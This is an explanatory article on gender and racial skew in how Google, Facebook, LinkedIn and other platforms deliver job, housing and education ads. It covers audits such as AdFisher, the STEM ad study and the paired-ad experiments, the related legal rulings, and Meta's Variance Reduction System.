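The two ads that most strongly indicated a male browser came from the Barrett Group, a career coaching service, and promoted executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male browsers and 318 times to the female ones. They made up 8.6% of the ads the male group received and 1.5% of the female group's. The ads that most strongly indicated a female browser were for a general job-listing service and a car dealer, though each appeared only a few dozen times. Some differences contradicted stereotypes. For example, an ad about becoming a youth counsellor appeared 310 times in male browsers and never in female ones.

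The other four experiments on gender found no significant difference. The classifier was right 48% of the time in a May run in which the browsers skipped the employment sites, and between 55% and 57% of the time in three July runs, one of them an exact repeat. AdFisher also found that browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received ads for a rehabilitation centre, while the comparison group received none. Unlike the gender result, this effect appeared again in July.

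In the July repeat, showings of the coaching ads fell from 2,170 to 48, all in 15 male browsers. Datta and colleagues considered this too few to establish significance, which is fair for a test that covers every ad at once. But the May result was a good reason to check this ad in particular. If the setting made no difference, the chance that all 15 browsers would be male is at most (1/2)^15, or about 1 in 33,000. The pattern therefore probably continued for as long as the ad ran. The evidence is still limited to one advertiser's ads on one website, and to users who differed only in a setting on a page.

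### Who could have caused the gap

Three years later, Michael Tschantz and AdFisher's two other creators worked with the legal scholars Jael Makagon and Deirdre Mulligan to study why men had been shown the job ads more often, which the experiment had left open. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) considered four possible sources of the gap: the advertiser, Google, rival advertisers and other users.

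The Barrett Group denied targeting by gender and said it had sought people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. Most such people are men, so these criteria could skew the audience toward men among real users. But the simulated users had all behaved identically, and Google had no evidence that the male ones were older or richer. If the criteria explain the gap, Google's software must have inferred age or income from the gender setting, using patterns it had learned from real people.

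The advertiser could also have targeted men deliberately. When the researchers placed their own ads, Google's review allowed them to target a job ad by gender. They also aimed a housing ad at interests used as proxies for gender, and 75% of its more than 23,000 impressions went to men.

Google suggested that other advertisers might have outbid the Barrett Group to show ads to women. Its software might also have learned that men clicked on the coaching ads more often, or that women preferred other ads. As with Sweeney's ads, researchers would need the companies' own records to tell these causes apart.

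Datta and colleagues concluded that probably nobody had broken the law. Title VII forbids job ads that indicate a preference for one sex, whatever the advertiser's intent. The rule can cover an ad's placement as well as its wording. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on separate newspaper columns for men's and women's jobs, even where the ads were neutral. But the rule applies only to employers, unions, employment agencies and joint labour-management committees. The Barrett Group coaches job seekers and Google sells ad space, so neither seemed to be covered.

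The Fair Housing Act has a similar rule that applies to anyone. If Google showed a housing ad more often to men, it might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others create. The 2018 paper argues that whether this defence works depends on who chose the audience.

| Cause of the skew | Would Section 230 protect Google? |
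|---|---|
| The advertiser targeted one sex | Probably, since Google only supplied a neutral tool |
| The advertiser chose keywords associated with one sex | Often, depending on how Google used them |
| Google's software learned to favour one sex | No, since Google chose the audience |
| Rivals outbid the advertiser for women | No, since Google still decided which ad appeared |

The last answer is the most debatable, because Google could reply that an auction applying the same rule to every bid is as neutral as a targeting menu. The paper responds that advertisers decide what to pay but not who finally sees an ad.

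### A neutral ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker, the economists who later bought ads on Sweeney's names, had already studied this last possibility. *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) describes their 2016 work with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They ran the same Facebook ad, which had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries. Each campaign targeted men and women over 18 and initially offered at most 20 cents a click. They paused a campaign at the end of the day once more than 5,000 people had seen the ad. In 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, they had to raise the bid to as much as 60 cents.

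| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Women's as a share of men's | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 87% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 75% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 69% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 73% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 84% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
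| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 80% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 78% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Men received 28% more impressions than women. The gap in people reached was wider, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men who saw it. This probably explains why Lambrecht and Tucker (2021) write in *Algorithm-Based Advertising* that women aged 25–34 were 40% less likely than men to see the ad, although the table shows only 25% fewer impressions for them. Their regression estimates imply a gap of about 37% in people reached at that age.

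Clicks do not explain the difference, since women clicked more often than men in every age group. The gap in people reached also did not vary significantly with a country's wealth or with World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality. This comparison is rough, because many countries had no data and Lambrecht and Tucker counted them as below the median. When they used impressions instead of people reached, the gap varied significantly with two of the five measures. It was wider where more women worked and narrower where more women had secondary schooling.

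It is harder to rule out that Facebook had fewer women to show the ad to. Lambrecht and Tucker cite figures showing that women make up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide but hold only 44% of profiles, and women also received 44% of the ad's impressions. The match may be a coincidence, because the campaign gave small countries almost as much weight as large ones, while the worldwide figure mostly reflects large ones. Still, if the potential audience was 44% female, there was no overall skew in impressions, whereas if it was 59% female, the skew was much larger than it appears from the raw numbers. A count of the men and women available in each country would have settled this.

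### How a retailer can crowd out a job ad

Lambrecht and Tucker's preferred explanation is competition from other advertisers. Suppose 1,000 ad slots come up, half on women's screens and half on men's. A job advertiser bids 20 cents a click for anyone. A shop selling household goods bids $1 a click, but only for women, and can afford 300 impressions. As in the STEM test, women are a little more likely than men to click on the job ad. The two ads have equal quality scores, and the platform ranks them by bid times predicted click rate.

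| Slots | Job ad's value per impression | Shop's value per impression | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 women's slots, shop bidding | 20¢ × 1.2% = 0.24¢ | 100¢ × 1% = 1¢ | Shop |
| 200 women's slots, shop out of money | 0.24¢ | none | Job ad |
| 500 men's slots | 20¢ × 1% = 0.20¢ | none | Job ad |

The job ad reaches 500 men and 200 women, so 71% of its impressions go to men, although women like it better and the employer asked to reach both. The employer would have to offer more than 83 cents a click to beat the shop.

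The employer would not notice from its bills that its ad was reaching fewer women than men. It wins ad slots for women only when the shop isn't bidding, so it pays no more for those slots than it would if the shop never bid. Lambrecht and Tucker's bills fit this pattern, averaging $0.12086 a click for men and $0.12087 for women.

They therefore examined the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each age group and sex. The average recommendation was 45 cents a click, far above their starting limit of 20 cents, and it was about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The premium was largest for women aged 25–44, at roughly 10 to 13 cents. These premiums fit the results only loosely, because women aged 45–54 received 27% fewer impressions than men but had an estimated premium of just 3 cents.

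Data from one retailer of fashionable household goods suggested why advertisers might pay more to reach women. Among people who clicked on the retailer's ads, women were more likely than men to put a product in their shopping cart, and the difference was greatest among the young. The same pattern may not hold for other advertisers.

Lambrecht and Tucker also ran small US campaigns on three other platforms. The costs per thousand impressions below are calculated from their figures for spending, clicks and impressions.

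| Platform | Impressions, women | Impressions, men | Cost per 1,000, women | Cost per 1,000, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 1,983,915 | 2,531,798 | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| Google display ads | 26,817 | 38,000 | $3.42 | $1.84 |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | $4.70 | $5.61 |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | $0.59 | $0.71 |

Men received more impressions on all four platforms. An impression cost more for women than for men on Facebook and Google, but less on Instagram and Twitter. On Instagram, men clicked about twice as often as women, which could explain the skew without any difference in price, although only about four women clicked at all. The Twitter figures are harder to reconcile with the theory that women saw the ad less because they cost more to reach. They do not support the theory, but they do not refute it either, because the bills leave out every auction the ad lost.

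### Later tests of the price explanation

The AdFisher study assigned gender settings to its users at random, which makes it very likely that the setting caused the difference in the ads they saw, but the researchers knew nothing about the Barrett Group's bids or targeting. Lambrecht and Tucker ran their own ad, so they knew its targeting was neutral, and they measured how it reached real people. But they did not assign anything at random, so they called their study a field test, not an experiment, and described their evidence on rival bids as "suggestive rather than conclusive".

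*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) provided a stronger test by holding competition from other advertisers constant. It ran several job ads on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and targeted at the same audience. The ads for lumberjacks and taxi drivers still reached different proportions of men and women. Rival bids could have skewed both ads towards men, but they can't explain the difference between the two, so Facebook's software must also have responded to the content of the ads.

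More recent evidence suggests that prices and clicks can both affect who sees an ad. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a US state agency's Google search ads for a website that helps people start businesses. The study covered 31 weeks in 2024. In a campaign designed to maximise clicks, 55% of impressions went to users Google had labelled male, excluding users with no gender label. Men also clicked more often in this campaign. A second campaign, designed to maximise visits that led to further clicks on the website, was shown slightly more often to women.

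In early 2025 the agency split its budget equally between ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women. Spending in the first campaign was almost exactly even, but men received 52% of the impressions, which implies that showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man. The price gap shrank when the agency's ads also targeted users whose gender Google did not know. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of the original skew, but a 10% premium seems too small to explain a gap like the one on Instagram.

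### Whether a skew caused by prices is discrimination

One view is that nobody in the auction has discriminated against women, because the employer asked to reach everyone, the shop wanted female customers, and the platform sold each slot by the same rule. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Facebook's vice president of ads, Rob Goldman, replied that a campaign may reach more men or more women for many reasons, including how people respond and how much other advertisers want the same audience. The article added that a skew caused by cost would be legal. Lambrecht and Tucker's paper more cautiously described the law on targeted ads as unsettled.

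The opposing view is that women hear about fewer careers because of their sex, whatever anyone intended. The shop also openly bases its bid on sex, so the job ad's skew results from another advertiser's choice about sex. The 2018 paper goes further and assigns the platform the same responsibility it would have if no rival had bid.

Economists have often expected markets to weaken discrimination. In Gary Becker's theory, employers who refuse to hire a group leave good workers available at lower wages, and less prejudiced competitors profit by hiring them. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that the ad auction works the other way, because women are more expensive to reach and an advertiser saves money by neglecting them. There is therefore less reason to expect competition to remove the skew.

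In slides for an early version of *Algorithmic Bias?* (2017), Lambrecht and Tucker left open whether to call the result discrimination. A disparate-impact claim would depend on whether saving money justifies the skew and whether a fairer method, given its cost, would serve the advertiser as well.

The simplest correction would be for an advertiser to run separate campaigns for men and women and pay more for the women's. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the ad because a rule meant to prevent discrimination did not allow job ads aimed at one sex. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the platform's code would not have helped much either, since it would probably have shown only a program that keeps advertisers' costs down. They suggest that platforms let advertisers have an ad shown equally to the groups they choose.

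Another approach changes the bids and leaves the auction as it is. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (2019) works out how an advertiser can keep the balance of men and women in its audience within a set limit at the lowest extra cost. The advertiser should sometimes bid more than an impression is worth to it, because reaching one more woman now allows it to buy cheap impressions from men later. An employer could do this only if the platform let it place different bids for men and women.

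The state agency could correct the skew by splitting its campaign into separate ads for men and women because the ads were not for jobs, housing or credit, where Google bars US advertisers from targeting by gender. Both sets of ads cost more per impression than the original campaign, so the same budget reached a more balanced but smaller audience.

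## Facebook ads: from advertisers' exclusions to the platform's own choices

Nobody had asked Facebook to show the STEM ad to more men than women, but advertisers could ask it to hide an ad from certain groups. In 2016, some of those groups were close to racial categories. Reporters at ProPublica bought an ad aimed at house hunters and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later, according to their article, *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*.

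Facebook assigned users an "ethnic affinity" based on the pages and posts they had liked, without asking their race. Steve Satterfield, a Facebook policy manager, said that affinity was not the same as race and that advertisers had ordinary reasons to exclude a group. For example, a company might leave Hispanic users out of an English-language campaign to compare it with a Spanish one. The category was still a proxy for race, and a landlord could use it to exclude people by race.

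The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids any ad for the sale or rental of a home that indicates a racial preference. John Relman, a civil rights lawyer, called Facebook's exclusion options "massively illegal" when the reporters showed them to him. ProPublica later clarified that its ad appeared in Facebook's housing categories but did not offer a home. The test was therefore better evidence of weak review at Facebook than of a breach of the Act. ProPublica contrasted Facebook with the New York Times, which agreed to screen housing ads after losing a lawsuit in 1989 and rejects phrases such as "whites only". Screening for such phrases could have missed the Facebook ad, because the exclusion was in the targeting instructions, which readers never see.

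In November 2016 Facebook said it would no longer let advertisers use ethnicity to target or hide ads for housing, jobs or credit, as *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported. In February 2017 it announced an automated system to enforce the rule. ProPublica tested the system later that year with dozens of rental ads that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad within three minutes except one that excluded people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22 minutes. It also approved an ad ProPublica bought that named no group but targeted Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white.

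Facebook blamed a "technical failure" and said its system had flagged millions of other ads. The reporters deleted each ad as soon as Facebook approved it, so the tests show which ads Facebook would approve, but not how many landlords placed ads like them. In 2019, to settle lawsuits, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code.

### One audience, two ads

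Removing targeting options limits what advertisers can do, but the platform still chooses who sees an ad within the audience they select. Its choices may matter more then, because advertisers who can't target narrowly leave it a larger audience to choose from. Facebook had argued in one lawsuit that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". *Discrimination through optimization*, the 2019 study by Ali and colleagues, gave good reason to doubt this. The team spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads.

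They buy two ads with the same audience, budget, bidding strategy and running time but different content, a method later researchers call paired ads. Rival bids and the mix of people online affect both ads, so if men make up 60% of the people who see one ad and 40% of those who see the other, the platform must have responded to the content.

Small gaps can arise by chance, so researchers calculate a test statistic:

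Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men among the people each ad reached, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share of men in the two audiences combined. If each ad reaches 1,000 people and the shares are 55% and 48%, Z is 3.1. That is above the threshold of 2.58 that Ali and colleagues used, which chance alone would exceed in about one test in a hundred. If each ad reached only 200 people, the same gap would give a Z of 1.4, which chance could easily explain.

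Before comparing different ads, the team checked whether the budget alone could skew delivery. They ran the same ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50, several times at each level. At very low budgets, more than 55% of the people reached were men, and at high budgets, fewer than 45% were. This fits the price explanation for the STEM ad, because a low-budget campaign loses more of the auctions for users whom other advertisers also want. Every later comparison therefore had to hold the budget constant.

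### Pictures that only software can see

Ali and colleagues created an ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics. Facebook delivered the first to an audience that was more than 75% male and the second to one that was more than 90% female. When the team removed the headline, text and picture and left only a web link, the audiences were 48% and 40% male. Restoring the headline and text made little difference, but restoring the picture brought back the large gap.

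The timing suggested that viewers' reactions did not cause the skew, since it appeared at the start of each campaign, before many people could have responded. In another run, the team swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

The team suspected that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself. To test this, they took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. To a person, each copy looked like a white square, but the file still contained the picture. They ran the ten originals, the ten copies and five blank images at the same time, with the same text and link.

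Facebook delivered the invisible pictures much as it delivered the visible ones. When the audience was all US adults, men made up about 60% of the people shown the masculine pictures and about 45% of those shown the feminine ones, whether or not the pictures were visible. With a smaller audience, matched from random phone numbers, the shares were 43% and 39%, a much smaller but still statistically significant gap.

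Everyone who received an invisible picture saw the same white square, so men's and women's reactions to it could not have caused the difference. The software must have read the file and predicted who would be interested. It had presumably learned to do this from how people responded to earlier ads, so the skew may still come from other people's clicks on other pictures. Sweeney had wondered whether Google learned from searchers' own clicks which ads to show for which names, but on Facebook an ad could start out skewed before anyone had clicked on it.

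### Inferring race from location

Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people an ad reached, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race from location, which Facebook reported by television market region. North Carolina's public voter records include each voter's name, address and race, so the team could upload lists in which all the voters from a given region were of the same race.

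| Regions | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Charlotte, Greensboro and two others | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

If Facebook reported that an ad for audience A had reached someone in Raleigh, that person was almost certainly white. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, and the team left these out.

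Running an ad on both audiences separates the effect of race from the effect of location. Suppose an ad for beach houses appeals to people in Wilmington whatever their race. It will seem to favour white users in audience A and Black users in audience B, and the two errors will roughly cancel out. If an ad favours white users in both audiences, the difference is more likely to be due to race.

Targeting an equal number of voters from each group does not guarantee an equal audience, because one group may use Facebook more or have fewer advertisers competing for its attention. The ads therefore again have to be compared with each other. An ad for a list of the year's best albums reached an audience that was 45% white. The audience was 80% white for a similar ad for country albums and 13% white for one for hip-hop albums.

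### Ads for jobs and homes

The team advertised eleven kinds of job, from artificial intelligence developer to janitor, and linked each ad to real listings. They made five versions of each ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

The audience for the lumber ads was about 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The audience for janitor jobs was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after the team corrected for 55 comparisons.

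The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender. For the job ads, the team used a larger audience of about 900,000 voters from each group, with all the white voters in one set of regions and all the Black voters in the other, and did not repeat the test with the regions swapped. If taxi work appealed more to people in Charlotte than in Raleigh, the taxi ad would appear to favour Black users. Facebook reported gender directly, so the figures for men and women do not have this problem.

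The housing test avoided this problem because the team ran every ad on both audiences. The ads offered cheap or luxury homes to rent or buy. Ads for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 73% Black, while ads for cheap houses to buy reached one that was 51% Black. A baseline ad that linked to Google's home page reached an audience similar to the one for luxury rentals. The ads for cheap houses reached relatively more white users than the baseline did. The team found little difference by gender.

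The researchers ran all these ads themselves, so they could not say how Facebook delivers lumber or housing ads in general. They called the differences "skew" and took no position on whether any of them broke the law.

### Interest and qualification

Facebook could reply that its software was doing what advertisers pay for. If few women click on ads for lumber jobs, showing those ads mostly to men gets employers more applicants for their money and spares women ads they don't want. Corpus and Koenecke cite other researchers who make a stronger version of this point, that when groups respond to an ad at different rates, equal delivery gets the advertiser fewer clicks even if every prediction is accurate.

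This defence seems adequate for album ads, but a person who never sees a job ad may miss the job. Ali and colleagues add that newspaper readers can see ads meant for other people by buying a different newspaper, while Facebook users can't easily find out which ads the software withheld. A woman who would happily work in a lumber yard may not see the ad because other women ignored similar ones. The transparent pictures also show that the software can predict a difference in interest where none could exist, though only in a test designed to fool it.

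Facebook could make a more serious legal defence by arguing that it was finding qualified people, most of whom happened to be men. An employer may prefer applicants who can do the job, and more men than women may have worked in lumber.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence by pairing jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but according to figures cited in the paper, 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The two ads should have reached similar shares of men and women if Facebook selected only on qualifications, whereas the Instacart ad should have reached a larger share of women than the Domino's ad if Facebook had learned from who usually does each job.

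They chose two more pairs in the same way and ran all the ads on both Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. Each pair ran on three separate audiences of North Carolina voters. Each ad had a $50 budget and received at least 340 impressions, often several thousand. The table shows how many of the three runs had a statistically significant gender skew. In the first two columns of results, the ads' objective was to attract applicants, which the platforms call conversion. In the last column, it was only to reach as many people as possible.

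| Job | Employer expected to reach more men | Employer expected to reach more women | Facebook, conversion | LinkedIn, conversion | Facebook, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

On Facebook, the conversion ads skewed in the expected direction for all three jobs. The Z scores for the sales job ads were 11 or more, far above the 1.96 threshold, so chance is an implausible explanation. The gaps narrowed when the ads aimed only for reach, which suggests that an advertiser's request for applicants increases the skew. Some skew remained, so Facebook could not attribute all of it to the advertiser's choice of objective.

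The single positive result on LinkedIn had a Z of 2.15. Nine independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result is weak evidence of skew. But the LinkedIn tests could also have missed a modest skew. LinkedIn does not report gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from the user's county, and the company hides the location when an ad reaches only one or two people there. In the runs for which they give full counts, this removed between 31% and 44% of impressions.

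In those runs, women received 54% of the remaining impressions for the Instacart ad and 49% for the Domino's ad. With so few impressions, the gap needed to be about 6.5 percentage points to be significant. For the sales ads in the same set, the gap was in the opposite direction, with women receiving 46% of impressions for the jeweller and 52% for the car dealer. LinkedIn therefore showed no consistent pattern, and any skew it had was probably much weaker than Facebook's.

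Pairing the jobs considerably weakens the defence that the skew reflects qualifications, but it does not rule out a difference in interest. Women may be more likely than men to apply to Instacart, perhaps because they already use it or know other women who work there. The 2021 study argues that the law allows for differences in qualifications, and that a group's past tendency to click is not a qualification. The experiment could not settle whether that tendency could legally justify a skew in some other way.

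### Ads for colleges

The same three researchers later applied their method to race. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired ads for public and for-profit colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have long been accused of targeting Black students, and the researchers cite evidence linking attendance at these colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults. If Facebook's software had learned from this history, it would show a for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black users.

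They chose pairs of colleges with very different student bodies, such as Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State, where 7% are. To limit differences in qualification and location, they used colleges that accept roughly half their applicants or more and offer part-time degrees online. Each audience contained 15,000 white and 15,000 Black voters from North Carolina, and, as before, they also ran every pair on a flipped version of the audience. The ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024.

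The first set of ads used near-identical text and a picture of the campus or a logo. In all six runs, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users. The difference was significant in every run except one of the two that paired American InterContinental University with Fort Hays State, whose student bodies differ less than those in the other pairs. In one run, the gap between Strayer and Colorado State was 7 percentage points.

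A second set used pictures from the colleges' own advertising. The for-profit colleges had mostly shown Black faces and the public ones mostly white faces, and the researchers chose one typical ad for each. The gap between Strayer and Colorado State grew to 11 points in one run, and the skew was now significant for all three pairs. Part of this increase came from the colleges' choice of picture, which Facebook's software then amplified.

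They also tested ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. All three universities' ads reached a larger share of Black users than the ads they were compared with, and two of the differences were statistically significant. Even if these universities now targeted every group equally, their ads could still reach relatively more Black users.

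An extra experiment shows why only the comparison within a pair is reliable. When the team inferred race from whole states instead of television regions, the audience for the same for-profit college ad was about 52% Black in one run and 70% in the flipped run. The difference may have arisen because people in Florida and North Carolina use Facebook differently.

The size of the gaps may not be typical of education ads, because the researchers picked pairs likely to reveal a skew. Black users may also have recognised Strayer's name more often or known someone who studied there, and Imana and colleagues acknowledge that both could play a part. But such familiarity partly results from whom the college recruited in the past, so using it to predict interest would repeat the old pattern. Meta now uses a system to reduce such skews in housing, job and credit ads, but not in education ads.

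### Other tools, platforms and countries

In some advertising tools, targeting and delivery are hard to separate. With a Lookalike Audience, an advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its current customers, and Meta finds other users who resemble them. If most of the customers are white, the new audience may be too, even though nobody specified race. Imana and colleagues (2025) cite an audit in which Sapiezynski and others found persistent demographic bias in this tool and in a related tool, Special Ad Audiences, despite the restrictions Facebook had accepted in 2019.

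Audits are harder where researchers have no voter records and must guess users' race or gender from other data. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) showed that errors in these guesses can hide a real skew. Suppose a method mislabels 20% of each of two groups, and two ads reach audiences that are truly 60% and 50% Black. The first audience will appear 56% Black (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and the second will still appear 50% Black. The measured gap is 6 points when the real one is 10, and a small study might miss it. The paper proposes a correction for the expected error, which makes a test more sensitive.

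Evidence from platforms other than Facebook is more limited. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) compared how many ads TikTok showed to accounts of different ages and genders. Younger accounts received significantly more ads. Accounts presented as men's also received more, but this difference was not significant, possibly because TikTok did not infer gender from the account names. We also cannot tell from the number of ads whether TikTok would show a particular job ad to more men than women.

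The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, and reported biases similar to those in the United States in all six countries, according to KVIA. Ads for mechanics went mostly to men, and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Unlike the comparison of Domino's and Instacart ads, this one does not control for qualifications, because mechanics and preschool teachers need different training.

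The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless found that the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, which Meta had to rebut. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* explains that the Institute treated showing job ads as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. In February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had failed to rebut the presumption and must revise the algorithm. Outside researchers can rarely prove why a platform's software favours one group, and this approach requires the company that has the records to explain the difference.

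Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, had reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to describe its plans, according to the report on LexisNexis. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was considering its options.

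## Lawsuits over ad delivery and Meta's attempt to correct it

The first US lawsuits over Facebook's ads dealt mainly with the choices it offered advertisers. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups sued the company, which settled in March 2019. Besides the limits on targeting already described, Facebook created a separate portal for placing housing, job and credit ads, as ProPublica reported. Advertisers who targeted a location had to include everyone within at least 15 miles. Facebook also put the ads in a searchable library, so people outside the target audience could find them.

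In August 2018, an official at the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint about both Facebook's targeting options and its delivery of housing ads. HUD formally charged the company with discrimination on 28 March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, which normally gives the government 30 days to sue. The two sides suspended that deadline and negotiated for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day.

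The government alleged that Meta's software used information about users' race, sex and other protected traits to predict who would find a housing ad relevant. As a result, it said, the people who saw an ad differed in make-up from the audience the advertiser had chosen. Meta denied wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement on 27 June without hearing testimony, and the agreement states that it is neither an admission nor a finding of liability.

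Meta paid the legal maximum penalty of $115,054, but this was trivial for a company of its size, and the changes to its advertising system mattered more. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build software that would reduce skews by sex and estimated race in who saw those ads. If Meta and the government could not agree on targets for the software, the settlement would lapse and the government could return to court.

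### Measuring the skew

Meta named the software the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the difference in make-up between the people who could have seen an ad and the people who did, not variance in the statistical sense.

The calculation starts with the eligible ratio, which is each group's share of the target audience. Meta weights each person by the number of ads of any kind they saw on its platforms in the previous 30 days. If a landlord targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and in those 30 days each man saw 200 ads and each woman saw 300, women account for 300,000 of the 500,000 impressions. The eligible ratio is therefore 60% women, although women are half the audience. The weighting reflects that heavy users offer more chances to show an ad.

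The delivery ratio is each group's share of the impressions the ad actually received. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible audience is 50% male and 50% female, and delivery is 40% male and 60% female, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would close the gap. The formula halves the sum because moving an impression changes the shares of two groups.

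The variance for race is calculated the same way, with four groups. If the eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and delivery is 12%, 18%, 62% and 8%, the differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, or 12%.

The settlement's main threshold, a variance of 10%, is fairly lenient. In the 40/60 example, men received 80% of the impressions their share of the audience would imply and women received 120%. The men's rate is therefore 67% of the women's, which would fail the four-fifths rule for hiring. The threshold protects small groups least. If 10% of an ad's eligible audience is Black, Meta could show the ad to no Black users, give their impressions to white users, and still have a variance of only 10%.

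Meta takes gender from users' profiles, but it has to estimate race. Its method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and combines census data on surnames and ZIP codes. In 2010, 53% of Americans called Jackson were Black. Suppose a Black American is four times as likely as anyone else to live in a particular ZIP code. The odds that a Jackson living there is Black are 53 × 4 to 47, a probability of 82%. In a ZIP code where a Black American is only a quarter as likely as anyone else to live, the odds are 53 to 47 × 4, a probability of 22%. Meta's threshold is 50%, so it would count the first Jackson as Black but not the second. Such guesses are often wrong, and the errors tend to make the groups look more alike than they are, so the real variance by race may be higher than measured.

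### Adjusting the bids

The most detailed technical account comes from Meta's engineers. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that learns by trial and error when to raise an ad's bid. A companion paper for a wider audience, Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), sets out the steps:

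1. Before launch, the software practises in a simulation, where it tries different adjustments and learns which ones reduce variance.
2. When a real ad starts running, the system leaves the first batch of impressions alone and only records them.
3. At the end of the batch, it counts the impressions by group, adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy, and calculates the variance.
4. During the next batch, it decides at each auction whether to raise the ad's bid for the user in question.
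5. It measures again after every batch and changes its approach as needed.

During training, the software earns a point for each impression that goes to a group that was under-served at the last measurement, and loses a point for each one that goes to an over-served group. If women were under-served and the next 100 impressions go to 60 women and 40 men, it scores 20.

The adjustment is a multiplier on the advertiser's bid. Suppose a landlord bids $2 a click, the platform predicts a 1.5% chance that a user will click, and the ad's quality score is worth one cent. The ad's total value is $2 × 0.015 + $0.01, or 4 cents, and it loses to a furniture ad worth 5 cents. A multiplier of 1.4 raises the landlord's total to $2 × 1.4 × 0.015 + $0.01, or 5.2 cents, and the landlord's ad wins.

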